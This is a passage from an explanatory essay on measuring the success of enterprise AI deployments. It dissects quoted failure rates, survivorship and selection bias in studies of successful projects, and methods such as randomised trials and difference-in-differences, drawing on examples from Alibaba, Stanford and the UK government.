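Three deployments, two bought and one built, would give the same percentages. Buying might still have worked better, because the authors saw far more attempts to build than to buy. They caution that companies that choose outside partners may differ in other ways from those that build their own tools.

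### What survives

The best-supported finding is that few organisations in the sample had a task-specific tool that anyone credited with a marked effect by mid-2025. Even at the top of the interval, the share was about 16%. Most of the others had never tried a task-specific tool, so the low share reflects slow adoption more than the technology itself.

General-purpose tools had clearly spread further, with 50% of organisations piloting them compared with 20% for task-specific tools. The gap between 40% and 5% in the chart's last row is less reliable, because the authors define successful implementation only for task-specific tools, and their summary describes the 40% as organisations that "report deployment". The chart may therefore compare tools that companies had deployed with tools that had shown results.

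The interviews also provide examples. Some organisations told the researchers that they had saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts, and a corporate lawyer described abandoning a $50,000 contract tool for ChatGPT. These accounts show that some AI tools save money and others are abandoned, but not how often either happens. They also concern the models of 2024 and early 2025, which vendors have since replaced with far more capable ones.

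### Failure rates without a count

Some widely quoted rates have no denominator. In August 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a study of why AI projects fail, based on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers. The study cited an estimate that more than 80% of AI projects fail. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* correctly presented the figure as one RAND had cited from other research, while Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* attributed it to RAND's own research. Interviews can reveal much about why projects fail, but they cannot produce a failure rate unless somebody counts the projects.

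The website MyBusinessFuture describes the 65 people as "65 documented enterprise AI initiatives" from 2022 to 2025, although RAND published before that period ended. The site also gives a success rate of 19.7%, which is impossible with 65 initiatives, since 12 successes would be 18.5% and 13 would be 20%.

Estimates of this size were circulating before RAND's study. Kahn (2022), in *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, mentioned recent surveys in which business leaders put the failure rate between 83% and 92%, but did not name them. It is unclear whether RAND's estimate comes from those surveys. Another popular figure, 85%, probably began as a forecast. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* traces it to a 2018 prediction by Gartner that 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" through 2022 because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. Gartner was making a prediction rather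 than counting failures, and a project that produces some erroneous outcomes can still be worth having.

### Abandoned projects

451 Research, part of S&P Global, surveyed 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe about their own organisations (S&P Global, 2025). It found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before they reached production, up from 17% a year earlier. Organisations also reported scrapping, on average, 46% of projects between proof of concept and broad adoption. The 42% is a share of companies and the 46% is an average share of projects, but the numbers are close enough to be mistaken for the same measure.

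The 46% is an average across organisations, which gives a small programme the same weight as a large one, so it may differ from the share of all projects that companies scrapped. If one company starts two projects and scraps neither, while another starts 100 and scraps 80, the average organisation scraps 40%, but the two companies together scrapped 78% of their 102 projects.

The news site CIO Dive reported that 42% of companies were abandoning most of their AI initiatives, but it omitted the qualifier "before they reach production" and compared "this year" with 2024. S&P Global had collected the answers for the later survey in late 2024 and for the earlier one in late 2023. Johnston (2025), in *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes*, had published the results by 13 January 2025. The rise from 17% to 42% therefore took place before 2025 began.

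Abandoning a project before production can also be sensible. The 42% includes both a company that tries ten cheap prototypes and keeps the best three, and a company that wasted millions on ten failures. In the same survey, 60% of organisations investing in AI had generative AI in production, and 76% reported a positive effect on revenue growth objectives. Yet 46% of respondents whose organisations had invested in generative AI saw no strong positive impact on any objective. This figure is unrelated to the 46% of projects scrapped. In Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail*, "fail" similarly means that companies abandoned at least half of their generative AI projects after proof of concept.

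### The same argument about software

Researchers had a similar dispute about ordinary software. The 1994 CHAOS report from the Standish Group, a research firm, put the success rate of software projects at 16%. To count as a success, a project had to finish on time and on budget, with every feature in the original specification.

*How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, by Jørgensen and Moløkken, identifies a serious problem with Standish's sample. Standish later said it had contacted a random sample of IT executives and asked them "to share failure stories". Choosing executives at random does little to make the results representative if they are then asked for failures. When the researchers asked for details of the method, Standish replied that providing them would be like giving away its business.

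They also found that people disagreed about which projects were included in another CHAOS figure, an average cost overrun of 189%. Standish had variously applied it to "challenged" projects, which finished late, over budget or with features missing, and to challenged and cancelled projects together. In a random sample of 50 web documents that quoted the figure, 16% applied it to all projects, and only 6% made clear that it covered challenged projects alone. Half the documents described a 189% overrun, and the other half took it to mean that projects cost 189% of their estimates, an overrun of 89%. Three earlier surveys that included successful projects had found average overruns of 33% or 34%.

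In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), Eveleens and Verhoef applied the Chaos Report's definition of success to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that the resulting figures did not reflect how those projects had gone. The definition measures how accurate the estimates were, and it counts errors in only one direction. A manager who expects a project to cost £1 million can budget £1.5 million, spend £1.2 million and record a success. If another manager budgets £1 million and spends £1.05 million, the project is classed as "challenged", although it was cheaper and the estimate was better. Eveleens and Verhoef argue that managing by such a measure corrupts good estimating.

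In *Assessing IT Project Success*, Varajão and Trigo asked 193 project managers to rate their last completed project for an outside client, and about 90% rated it above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. The CHAOS report for 2020 classed 31% of projects as successful, 50% as challenged and 19% as failed. Some of the difference comes from the denominator, because a survey of completed projects leaves out cancelled ones. But removing all the failed projects from the CHAOS figures raises the success rate only to 31 in 81, or 38%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how success was defined and who judged it, since a manager may well give a high rating to a useful system that arrived a month late.

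### Questions to ask of any rate

- What is one case? It may be a company, a project, a pilot, a tool or an employee, and a rate for one cannot stand in for a rate for another.
- Had every case in the denominator actually tried, and had it had time to succeed? Pilots still under way need a category of their own.
- What would a case have to do to count as a failure? Stopping a two-week trial and writing off a three-year programme should not count equally without a good reason.
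- How many cases is the percentage, as a whole number? Multiplying it by the sample size often exposes rounding, a different base or an invented figure. A count of zero needs care too. If none of 30 projects failed, the true failure rate could still be about 10%.
- How did the researchers find the cases, and what did they tell people the study was about?
- When did people answer? The year in a report's title may be later than the year it describes.
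- Who did the counting? If each article cites another article and the last one cites "some estimates", the number should not go into a business case.

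## Find the deployments that are missing

A study can count its cases correctly and still mislead if its sample is missing the failures. Some researchers leave failures out on purpose. In *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) of Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab examined 51 AI deployments at 41 organisations in seven countries, all of them successful. They cite the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail and set out to learn what the successful companies did differently.

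A deployment qualified only if it was live and part of people's normal work, teams had relied on it for at least three months, the company had measured the benefit, and other teams or sites could copy it. The researchers interviewed executives and project leaders for at least an hour at each company and also used internal reports and financial updates.

In every project whose development method the researchers could identify, the team started small, learned from the results and expanded, rather than following a fixed plan. In 61% of cases an earlier AI project had failed. When the researchers asked what had been hardest to fix, 77% of the answers concerned things like change management, data quality and redesigning processes. Some companies took weeks over work that took others years, and in their foreword the researchers attributed the difference in every case to the organization rather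 than the AI model.

A manager reading a playbook wants to know whether copying the successful deployments will improve their odds. The percentages may describe these 51 deployments accurately, but answering that question also requires knowing what the failed ones did.

### Why shared traits can mislead

Imagine 200 AI projects, of which 20 succeed. A researcher interviews the 20 successful teams and learns that all of them worked iteratively. The table shows two possible histories for the 180 projects that failed.

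| | Nearly all failures were iterative | Fewer than half were |
|---|---|---|
| Successful projects that were iterative | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Failed projects that were iterative | 171 of 180 | 72 of 180 |
| Success rate of iterative projects | 20 of 191 (10.5%) | 20 of 92 (22%) |
| Success rate of other projects | 0 of 9 | 0 of 108 |

The overall success rate is 10%. Learning that a project is iterative barely raises its estimated chance of success in the left-hand column, to 10.5%, but raises it to 22% in the right-hand column, even though the 20 interviews would be identical in both.

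Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

P(success | iterative) = P(iterative | success) × P(success) ÷ P(iterative)

Interviews with winners supply only the first term on the right, which here is 100%. The success rate of iterative projects is therefore the overall success rate divided by the share of all projects that are iterative. Interviews with winners can't establish that share, which is 95.5% in one column and 46% in the other.

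No project without iteration succeeded in either column. Nine such failures are only weak evidence that iteration matters, because nine projects that each have a 10% chance of success will all fail 39% of the time. With 108 such projects, the chance is about one in 90,000, so the right-hand column would be real evidence of a difference. Even then, iteration might not be the cause, since teams that are able to iterate may also have more patient managers.

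Iteration is probably common among failed AI projects too. An executive at a food delivery company told the researchers, "Probably 90% of the pilots and tests fail," and said the company keeps iterating until it finds the ones that work.

The finding about earlier failures is even harder to interpret, because it is consistent with an earlier failure making success either more or less likely. Suppose 12 of the 20 successes followed an earlier failure, close to the 61% in the Stanford sample. If 72 of the 180 failed projects did too, the success rate is 14% after an earlier failure and 7% otherwise, so experience seems to help. If 144 did, the rates are 8% and 18%, and an earlier failure is a bad sign. Companies can still use the 61% for budgeting, since it suggests they may have to pay for more than one attempt.

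### Correlations that selection creates or hides

Looking only at successes can create a correlation that doesn't exist among projects in general. Suppose that, of 400 projects, 100 have only clean data, 100 have only a strong executive sponsor, 100 have both, and 100 have neither, so the two advantages are unrelated. Projects with one advantage have a 20% chance of success, those with both have a 36% chance, and those with neither always fail.

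That produces 76 successes. A strong sponsor backed 36 of the 56 with clean data (64%) and all 20 with messy data. Projects with messy data needed a strong sponsor to get into this sample, so a researcher who saw only the successes might wrongly conclude that strong sponsors are drawn to messy projects. Statisticians call this collider bias because two separate causes meet in the outcome that the researcher selected on.

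Looking only at successful deployments can also hide an important cause. If a support agent needs a model of a certain quality, and anything better adds little, every successful company will have a model above that level. The choice of model will seem irrelevant among those companies, even though their deployments would have failed with a model below that level.

This is the main weakness in the claim that the difference was never the model, which is too strong even for Pereira and colleagues' own sample. They report that companies could freely swap one model for another in 42% of cases, which is believable for companies choosing among the leading models of 2025. But the choice of model was critical in 19% of cases, and in 35% of cases involving advanced tasks such as complex coding or compliance analysis. Technology that broke or wasn't mature enough had also caused failures in 16% of cases.

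The authors do make one kind of comparison, between failed and successful attempts at the same company. A translation company's first AI recruiting system failed because the team had not allowed for bias and expected AI to repair a broken process. The second time, the chief executive took charge, and the team fixed the process first, then built a working system in about a month. The authors conclude that the technology did not explain the difference. It helps that the company was roughly the same in both attempts, but the second team also had lessons from the first and probably newer models.

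Another of their findings, that security killed none of the projects they studied, is true almost by definition, because a project killed by a security department could not have been live for three months. The more detailed analysis covers only 12 cases with complete data. Elsewhere they list legal or compliance teams blocking a project as a cause of failure in 18% of cases, so these teams can do serious damage even to companies that eventually succeed.

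### Reviewing exceptions or approving everything

Pereira and colleagues also compared deployments by how closely people supervised the AI. Under what they call escalation, the AI handles at least 80% of the work alone, and people review the exceptions or a small sample. Under approval, a person checks every output before the company acts on it. The median productivity gain was 71% with escalation and 30% with approval.

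According to the paper, the gap partly reflects the type of task. Companies tended to use escalation for high-volume work where they could undo a mistake, and approval for regulated or high-stakes work. A doctor has to approve every clinical note, however good the software is. The averages for individual functions also don't always follow the headline comparison. Field service typically used approval and gained 80%, while claims processing typically used escalation and gained 50%.

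Good performance may also lead to light supervision, rather than the other way around, because a company can stop checking every output once the outputs are reliably right. The definition of escalation strengthens this link. It requires an AI system to handle 80% of its cases alone, which excludes a system that needs help with half of them.

Leaving out failed deployments could distort the comparison further. Suppose ten insurers try escalation and another ten try approval on the same kind of claim. With escalation, four become 71% more productive, while six withdraw the system after it makes expensive mistakes and end up 10% less productive. With approval, nine become 30% more productive and one withdraws the system with the same 10% loss. Interviews with only the 13 successful insurers would find gains of 71% with escalation and 30% with approval. Across all 20, the average gain would be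 22% with escalation and 26% with approval, so approval would be the better choice.

Those figures are invented, and the true failure rates could favour escalation. But a bias in this direction is plausible, because mistakes that nobody reviews are more likely to reach customers and get a system withdrawn.

The same concern applies to the study's finding about agents. The ten deployments classed as agentic, meaning that the AI completed multi-step tasks without human intervention, had a median gain of 71%, compared with 40% for other highly automated systems. In one, a supermarket chain handed its purchasing to an AI system and reported 40% less waste. A chain whose agent ordered food that nobody bought would have switched it off within weeks and never qualified for the study.

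### What studies of success are good for

Pereira and colleagues disclose the selection bias and say they don't claim to show how common success is. They asked about failures, false starts and abandoned pilots in every interview. In their chapter on data, they add that a sample of successes probably underrepresents companies that couldn't overcome their data problems.

That defends the sample well but the advice less well, because the failures they heard about all happened at companies that later succeeded. For example, wherever they could identify who sponsored both the failed and the successful attempt, it was the same executive. They infer that a company loses valuable knowledge when it changes sponsors after a failure. This is plausible, but the sample leaves out companies that kept the same sponsor and failed twice, and companies that failed once and gave up.

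Even a sample of only successful deployments can show that something is possible, because one case is enough. One logistics company in the study had seven people processing invoices. It first cut its 750 invoice templates to a few hundred, and its president checked progress every week. The AI system reached production in eight weeks, and the company then needed two people instead of seven. Another company with many invoices to process can learn a lot from this account, including how much cleanup came before the AI.

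Successful deployments can also show that a condition isn't necessary. Only 6% of the Stanford deployments began with data that was fully ready for AI, so companies can evidently succeed without it. But even if all the successful companies share a trait, it may not be necessary, because almost every company might have it.

Unusual successes can also suggest where to look for causes. BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, gives an example from the early days of AIDS, when HIV infection was nearly always fatal. The few infected people who did not develop the disease gave researchers important clues. These patients were so informative because doctors already knew what usually happened to infected people, but researchers often lack this kind of knowledge about AI deployments.

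### Interviewing the failures as well

Robert Brinkerhoff developed a method that keeps the detail of success stories while including failures. *The Success Case Method* describes a study in two parts. The evaluator first surveys a programme's participants, or searches its records, to find those who report the most and least success. The evaluator then interviews a handful from each extreme to establish what they did, what resulted, and what helped or hindered them. BetterEvaluation's *Success case method* adds two steps before the survey, planning the study and writing down what success should look like.

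The survey shows how common success is, provided enough people answer, and the interviews suggest reasons for it. In a study of sales staff with new laptops, almost every successful user had received training and support from a district manager, while almost everyone who got little from the laptops had lacked that support. If Brinkerhoff had interviewed only the successful users, he could not have known whether the unsuccessful ones had received the same help.

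He found a clearer example at a beer distributor. On average, its drivers brought back nearly 40% of their beer unsold, which had become expensive because the company now had to unload and refrigerate it every night. According to company records, three of the 52 drivers returned with almost empty trucks. These three talked to the warehouse staff about what to load, and they read local newspapers to find events where people would drink beer. Other drivers sat in a restaurant while the loaders filled their trucks. The company trained everyone in the three drivers' methods, and within two months unsold loads had fallen to historic lows.

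The training may be only part of the cause, because the company also introduced a pay incentive and coached struggling drivers. The three drivers might also have had easier routes. Comparing both extremes rules out traits that everyone shares as explanations, but the two groups may still differ in other ways.

Brinkerhoff insists on evidence that "would stand up in court", and one of his stories shows the limits of that standard. A financial adviser named Anne was managing less than $250,000 and ranked last in her region. Eight months after a training course, she was managing more than $1.6 million and ranked in the top 15% nationally. When an executive scoffed, Brinkerhoff replied that the story could be false only if Anne, her manager, her colleagues and the company's records were all wrong.

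This is convincing evidence that Anne's results improved, but much weaker evidence that the course was the reason. Brinkerhoff and his colleagues had surveyed several hundred advisers, and in a group that large, a few people who start near the bottom may rise sharply in any eight months. Brinkerhoff accepts that the method is biased in its choice of cases and cannot be used to judge a whole programme.

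A researcher could adapt the method to AI by asking each company for a list of every AI project it had started since a given date. The researcher would then interview the teams with the best and worst results. If iteration was as common in the failures as in the successes, it would no longer belong in the playbook.

### Other filters

Failed deployments can disappear from the evidence without researchers deliberately excluding them, because vendors' data usually covers current customers. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) drew on usage by more than a million business customers and a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises. It reported that the number of paying business customers had risen by 143% in a year, but that figure doesn't show how many customers left. A vendor that starts with 100 customers grows by 143% if it loses none and gains 143, or if it loses 40 and gains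 183.

The data also shows how much a stricter filter can change a result. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month, 19% had never tried its data analysis tool, compared with 3% of daily users. A researcher who sampled only daily users would conclude that almost everyone had tried the tool.

OpenAI also reported that users saved 40 to 60 minutes per active day. If an active day is one on which someone uses the product, a worker who saves 50 minutes on each of five active days a month saves an average of 12.5 minutes per working day in a 20-day month. An employer who multiplied 50 minutes by every working day would overestimate the time saved by a factor of four.

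Published case studies are also a selective sample, because vendors have little reason to publicise failures and their customers have little reason to let them. OpenAI presented six, of varying quality. The home improvement retailer Lowe's reported that online visitors who used its AI adviser were more than twice as likely to buy, but someone who asks how much grout to buy may already be close to a purchase. The job site Indeed ran experiments in which AI-written explanations raised the number of applications people started by 20%. That is much better evidence, though OpenAI still chose which experiment to publish.

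OpenAI lists executive sponsorship, reusable workflows and deliberate change management among the practices of leading firms. It also concludes that organisational readiness, rather than model performance, is now the main constraint. This resembles the Stanford conclusion but adds little independent support, because both groups looked mainly at organisations that had kept using AI, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying that its models are good enough.

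Surveys of working systems have a similar gap. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) collected 306 survey responses from people who build AI agents and interviewed 20 teams. Its main results are based on 86 systems in production or pilots. In the survey, 68% of the agents took no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

The survey's instructions favoured successful systems. The researchers asked respondents who had worked on several agents to choose one, and suggested picking either the one they knew best or the one closest to production with the most users. Among respondents who had compared their agent with other software or human work, 83% preferred the agent. Most teams that preferred the alternative would have had no agent to report on.

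Pan and colleagues acknowledge participation bias and say that readers should not treat their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They partly address this by publishing results for all the systems in the survey, including prototypes and retired agents. Agents in the full set took more steps without human intervention than those in use. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because teams restrict agents as they move them towards production, to make them more reliable. The less restricted agents may also have been the ones that never reached production.

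Pan and colleagues report that 38.7% of teams with agents in use had compared them with an alternative, against 34% of all teams. Those percentages fit 12 of 31 teams and 16 of 47, which would leave 4 of 16 (25%) among teams without agents in use. Deployed agents might be more likely to have passed a comparison, but with only 16 teams without agents in use, the difference could easily be chance.

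The two studies of successful systems also seem to support opposite advice about supervision. Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed worked under tight human control, whereas Pereira and colleagues found the largest gains where people intervened least. Neither study shows how often tightly and loosely supervised systems fail, so a company can't settle the question by picking one.

### When the first sites are unusual

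A sound experiment doesn't remove the problem if the places that run it are unusual. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) studied an information campaign by Opower, a company that worked with electricity utilities to encourage customers to save energy. Opower tested the campaign in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households, which makes it one of the best available cases for checking whether early results hold up.

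Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the programme's effect at the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also began with the customers who used the most energy, so the effect shrank as they expanded to others. The first ten trials together gave a misleading forecast even though each could have accurately measured the effect on its own households. Allcott concluded that this kind of bias can persist "even after many replications".

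The broadband company could make the same mistake internally. Suppose it first gives its agent to the billing team, which volunteered and gets the most repetitive questions, and the team saves 40% of its time. The board then budgets for a 40% saving in every department, including the one that diagnoses faulty lines. The agent may save much less time there, even if the company measured the billing team's saving perfectly.

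With AI, results from early sites could also understate how well later sites will do, because early sites use older models and discover most of the technical problems. A company that wants a forecast for all its departments could choose the first few at random from the full list. If it has to start with volunteers, it should revise the forecast as soon as results arrive from departments that did not volunteer.

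### How large the bias can be

Finance researchers have measured survivorship bias more carefully than researchers in most other fields. Fund companies often close or merge mutual funds that do badly, so a database of funds that exist today omits many poor performers. Because funds' past returns are on record, researchers can add the missing funds back and see how much the average return changes.

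*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997) lists earlier estimates of survivorship bias, which range from 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points a year. The highest comes from a study of funds that had survived for ten years. The later published version, by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, found an annual bias of 0.07 points in one-year samples and 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. An investor who expects 7% a year but earns 6% ends up with 13% less than expected after 15 years.

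A little algebra shows when the bias will be large. If a share d of cases disappears, then

average of survivors − average of all cases = d × (average of survivors − average of those that disappeared)

If 5% of funds disappear and they trail the survivors by 4 points, the survivors' average is 0.2 points too high. AI projects disappear much more often. In S&P Global's survey, organisations scrapped an average of 46% of them. If the surviving projects gained £200,000 each and the scrapped ones lost £50,000 each, the average across all projects would be £85,000, which is £115,000 below the survivors' average. These amounts are invented, but with so many projects missing, even a moderate difference between surviving and scrapped projects matters.

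Selection also hides a pattern in mutual fund data. Carhart and colleagues found that looking only at surviving funds weakens the evidence that good and bad performance persists. If a company closes any fund that does badly two years running, every surviving fund that had a bad first year must have had a better second year, so poor performance seems to correct itself.

Adding discontinued cases back into the sample does not remove all bias, because some ended through bad luck. A fund with a capable manager may have two terrible years and close before its results can recover, so its short record makes the manager look worse than they were. A study summarised by the CFA Institute (2013), an association for investment professionals, estimates this "reverse survivorship bias" at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points a year. An AI project that a company cancels after one bad quarter may leave a similarly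 unfair record, especially if most of its benefits were due later.

### Start from a list made before the results

In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) avoided relying on survivors by following every fund that existed at the end of 1976. That list was complete before anyone knew which funds would do well. When a fund merged with another, they used the merger terms to calculate what its investors had received.

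An evaluator can do the same with AI projects. The broadband company could list every project it approved in the first quarter of 2025, using budget requests, purchase orders and security reviews, since the people involved may have forgotten the projects that produced nothing. It would then record whether each one is still running, finished as planned, moved to another system or stopped. Projects that nobody can trace should stay on the list, marked as unknown.

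The reason a deployment ended matters, because some customers who leave a vendor have still succeeded. One retailer in the Stanford study cancelled its contract with a specialist vendor after rebuilding the same tool with a general-purpose model, so it still had a working system.

Buyers can apply the same approach to a vendor's references. They could ask how many customers signed up two years ago, how many still use the product, and whether they can speak to a few that left, instead of asking for three satisfied customers. If the vendor refuses to answer, the buyer at least knows that the satisfied customers are a selected group of unknown size.

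## Compare with what would have happened without the AI

A full list of an organisation's AI projects shows how each turned out, but to work out what the AI contributed, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it. Four common methods are choosing at random who gets the system, introducing it in some places before others, finding similar people who did not get it, and comparing results before and after. All four require assumptions, and the before-and-after comparison requires the strongest.

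### Choosing at random

If a lottery decides which employees get an AI tool, those who get it and those who don't will be alike on average, even in things nobody measured, such as enthusiasm for new technology. Any later difference between the two groups comes from the tool or from chance, as long as giving the tool to one person doesn't change anyone else's results.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report one of the largest workplace experiments of this kind. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 customer-support workers, chosen at random from 5,940 who had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. Over four weeks in early 2024, access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length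 of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customers' average rating rose by 0.042 on a five-point scale.

The assistant had no detectable effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules about what workers could offer customers stayed the same. AI can help a worker who isn't allowed to give a refund refuse faster and more politely, but the customer still doesn't get the refund. The experiment tested models from early 2024, so the size of its effects is weak evidence of how well current tools work.

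An employer can randomise teams instead of individuals, which makes it harder for colleagues to share the tool across the two groups. But ten teams of 20 provide much less evidence than 200 people assigned separately, because teammates have the same manager and do similar work. An employer can also randomise tasks, as the research organisation METR did in its experiments with software developers, which the next section covers.

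The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests a mixture of the two for small workforces. In its example, 12 officers assess grant applications over 20 working days, with a different random half using an AI fraud detector each day. That would give 120 officer-days with the AI and 120 without. (The guidance gives 60 of each, which would be right for a ten-day trial.) However, switching between two ways of working may confuse the officers and produce results that wouldn't hold if they always worked the same way.

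Even a properly randomised trial can be misread if it compares the share of rejections overturned on appeal and not the number. In another version of the guidance's example, officers with the AI reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, or about 2,000, and officers without it reject 5% of another 20,000, or about 1,000. Applicants overturn the same share of rejections on appeal in both groups, and the guidance takes this as a sign that the AI did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications. But if that share were 2%, there would be about 40 wrongful rejections with the AI and 20 without it.

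An employer that plans to give everyone the tool can randomise the order in which people get it. Nobody misses out for long, but the comparison ends once everyone has the tool. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its support workers the day after the experiment ended, so the experiment can't show whether the gains lasted.

### The effect of the offer and the effect of use

Suppose an employer offers a tool to 1,000 staff, chosen at random from 2,000. Only 40% of them use it, and the 1,000 spend an average of 12 minutes a day less on the same work than the staff who received no offer. These 12 minutes are the intention-to-treat effect. If the offer changes nothing for people who don't use the tool, the 400 users must account for the whole saving of 12,000 minutes, which is 30 minutes each:

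effect on users = intention-to-treat effect ÷ share who use the tool = 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30

Comparing users with non-users, without the lottery, could overstate the time saved, because keen, well-organised staff may be more likely to try the tool. If they were already 15 minutes a day faster at the same work, the comparison would show a saving of 45 minutes a day, but 15 of those minutes would have nothing to do with the AI.

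The calculation depends on its assumption about non-users. If the 600 non-users each lose five minutes a day correcting their colleagues' AI-written drafts, the users must have saved 15,000 minutes in total, or 37.5 each. If the non-users instead gain five minutes because colleagues interrupt them less, the users saved 22.5 minutes each. The intention-to-treat effect is 12 minutes in every case, which is a good reason to report it first.

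At Alibaba, workers with access used the assistant in 29% of their chats on an average day. Ni and colleagues estimated that using it in every chat rather than none cut the time to identify the problem by 27.6% and chat length by 4.1%, roughly four times the effects of access. To check the assumption about non-users, they looked at the roughly 18% of workers with access who never used a suggestion and found no significant effects on them. This supports the assumption, although a test on around 500 people could miss a small effect.

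Weaker performers sometimes use AI more than stronger ones. In the Alibaba experiment, workers in the lowest-rated fifth used the assistant in 39% of their chats, compared with 18% for those in the highest-rated fifth. Simply comparing heavy users with light users could have made it look as if the assistant lowered customer ratings.

If everyone already has access to the tool, an employer can still randomise encouragement to use it, such as training or reminders. Suppose the encouragement raises the share of staff using the tool from 40% to 50%, and the average time saved across all staff by 3 minutes. The average effect on the people it persuaded is then 3 ÷ 0.1, or 30 minutes. This calculation is valid only if the encouragement saves time by getting more people to use the tool, and in no other way. It would be wrong if a training course also taught existing users to write better instructions.

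### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

A before-and-after comparison of the Alibaba data would greatly overstate the assistant's effect. Among workers who received the assistant, the average chat length fell 5%, from 534 seconds in the four weeks before they received it to 508 seconds in the four weeks after. In the randomised comparison, the assistant reduced chat length by only 1.1%. The two calculations average the chats differently, so the gap is approximate, but most of the improvement would probably have happened without the assistant. Most of the workers had started the job only four or five months earlier and were still learning it.

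Timing is another problem, because companies often buy a new system when things are going badly. Unusually bad periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean. If the broadband company buys its AI agent after a storm causes a record month of complaints, complaints will fall whether or not the agent works.

Regression to the mean may also have distorted one of Ni and colleagues' most striking results. They sorted workers into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the assistant arrived, and estimated that access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by 0.28 points in the top fifth. But some workers were in the bottom fifth because they'd had a bad month, and their ratings would have recovered without AI. Similarly, some in the top fifth had had a good month, and their ratings would have fallen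 anyway. Among bottom-fifth workers with the assistant, the average rating rose by 0.80 points, from 2.18 to 2.98. This is almost exactly the estimated effect, which implies that their ratings wouldn't have recovered at all without the assistant. Unless the method allowed for recovery separately in each fifth, the assistant probably helped the weakest workers less than the estimate suggests, and harmed the strongest less. The overall results don't have this problem, because natural recovery would affect both randomised groups equally.

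Organisations also tend to change several things at once. In the guidance's hypothetical example, a chatbot arrives on a website two months after a general overhaul of the site, and then satisfaction rises and calls to the help centre fall. The evaluators use contribution analysis: they write down how the chatbot should have produced these results, then look for evidence of each step and of other explanations. For example, they find that each user turned to the chatbot more often after the AI arrived. This kind of evidence can make it more or less believable that the chatbot contributed, but it can't measure how much.

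### Staggered rollouts

Many companies introduce a system office by office, so an evaluator can use the offices still waiting as a comparison. Suppose the broadband company gives its support staff in Leeds an AI assistant in July, while staff in Cardiff don't get it until January. The table shows how many problems each worker solves per hour.

| | January to June | July to December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
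| Leeds | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Cardiff | 3.6 | 4.2 | +0.6 |

The method called difference-in-differences subtracts Cardiff's change from Leeds's:

effect = (Leeds after − Leeds before) − (Cardiff after − Cardiff before) = 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4

A before-and-after comparison in Leeds would have given 1.0, but that includes the effect of whatever improved both offices. Comparing the two offices only after July would have given 0.8, which includes the lead Leeds already had.

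The method assumes that without the assistant, Leeds would have improved by as much as Cardiff did. If the company chose Leeds first because it had an energetic new manager, the assumption fails. An evaluator can check whether the two offices improved by similar amounts in earlier months, though that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to. The result also depends on whether improvement is measured in problems an hour or as a percentage. Cardiff improved by 0.6 problems an hour, or 17%. If Leeds would also have improved by 17%, it would have reached 4.67, and the effect is 0.33 instead of 0.4.

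The comparison becomes harder once Cardiff has the assistant too. Suppose Cardiff's staff gain 0.4 problems an hour from the assistant, while staff in Leeds gain another 0.3 as they get better at using it. Comparing the two changes would put the effect in Cardiff at only 0.1. This could realistically happen, since use of Alibaba's assistant grew throughout the four weeks. The safest comparison is with offices that don't have the assistant yet.

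*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), is the best-known study of a staggered rollout. They followed 5,172 customer-support workers as a company gradually gave them an AI assistant for technical problems. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and by more for less experienced workers. According to a later study by Ni and colleagues, *Generative AI at Work* found little average change in customer satisfaction or in the share of problems resolved. Ni and colleagues also found that workers got faster, but not that customers were much more likely to have their problem solved.

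### Three evaluations of one assistant

After a rollout is over, an evaluator can look for similar people who did not get the system. In one of the guidance's invented cases, 300 medical practices volunteer to pilot an AI device for patients with lung disease. Practices with sicker patients may have been keener to volunteer, so the evaluators match patients by age, severity and other characteristics, and then apply difference-in-differences. This assumes that no unmeasured difference between the two groups would affect how their health changes.

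The British government's evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, show how hard that assumption is to meet. The newest is *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026). The department gave licences to 3,549 staff, most of whom had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues. It then surveyed 1,716 of them and 2,535 staff without licences about how long they spent on eight routine tasks.

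Copilot users reported spending 10 minutes a day less on tasks than non-users. Adjusting for grade, age, type of job and health barely changed the figure, but adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19 minutes. The department suggests that people keen on AI may spend longer on such tasks in the first place. That may be right, but the department asked users about their interest after they had used Copilot for months, and it acknowledges that the experience may have changed their answers. Since adjusting for one factor nearly doubled the estimate, adjusting for another that the department didn't ask about might change it just as much.

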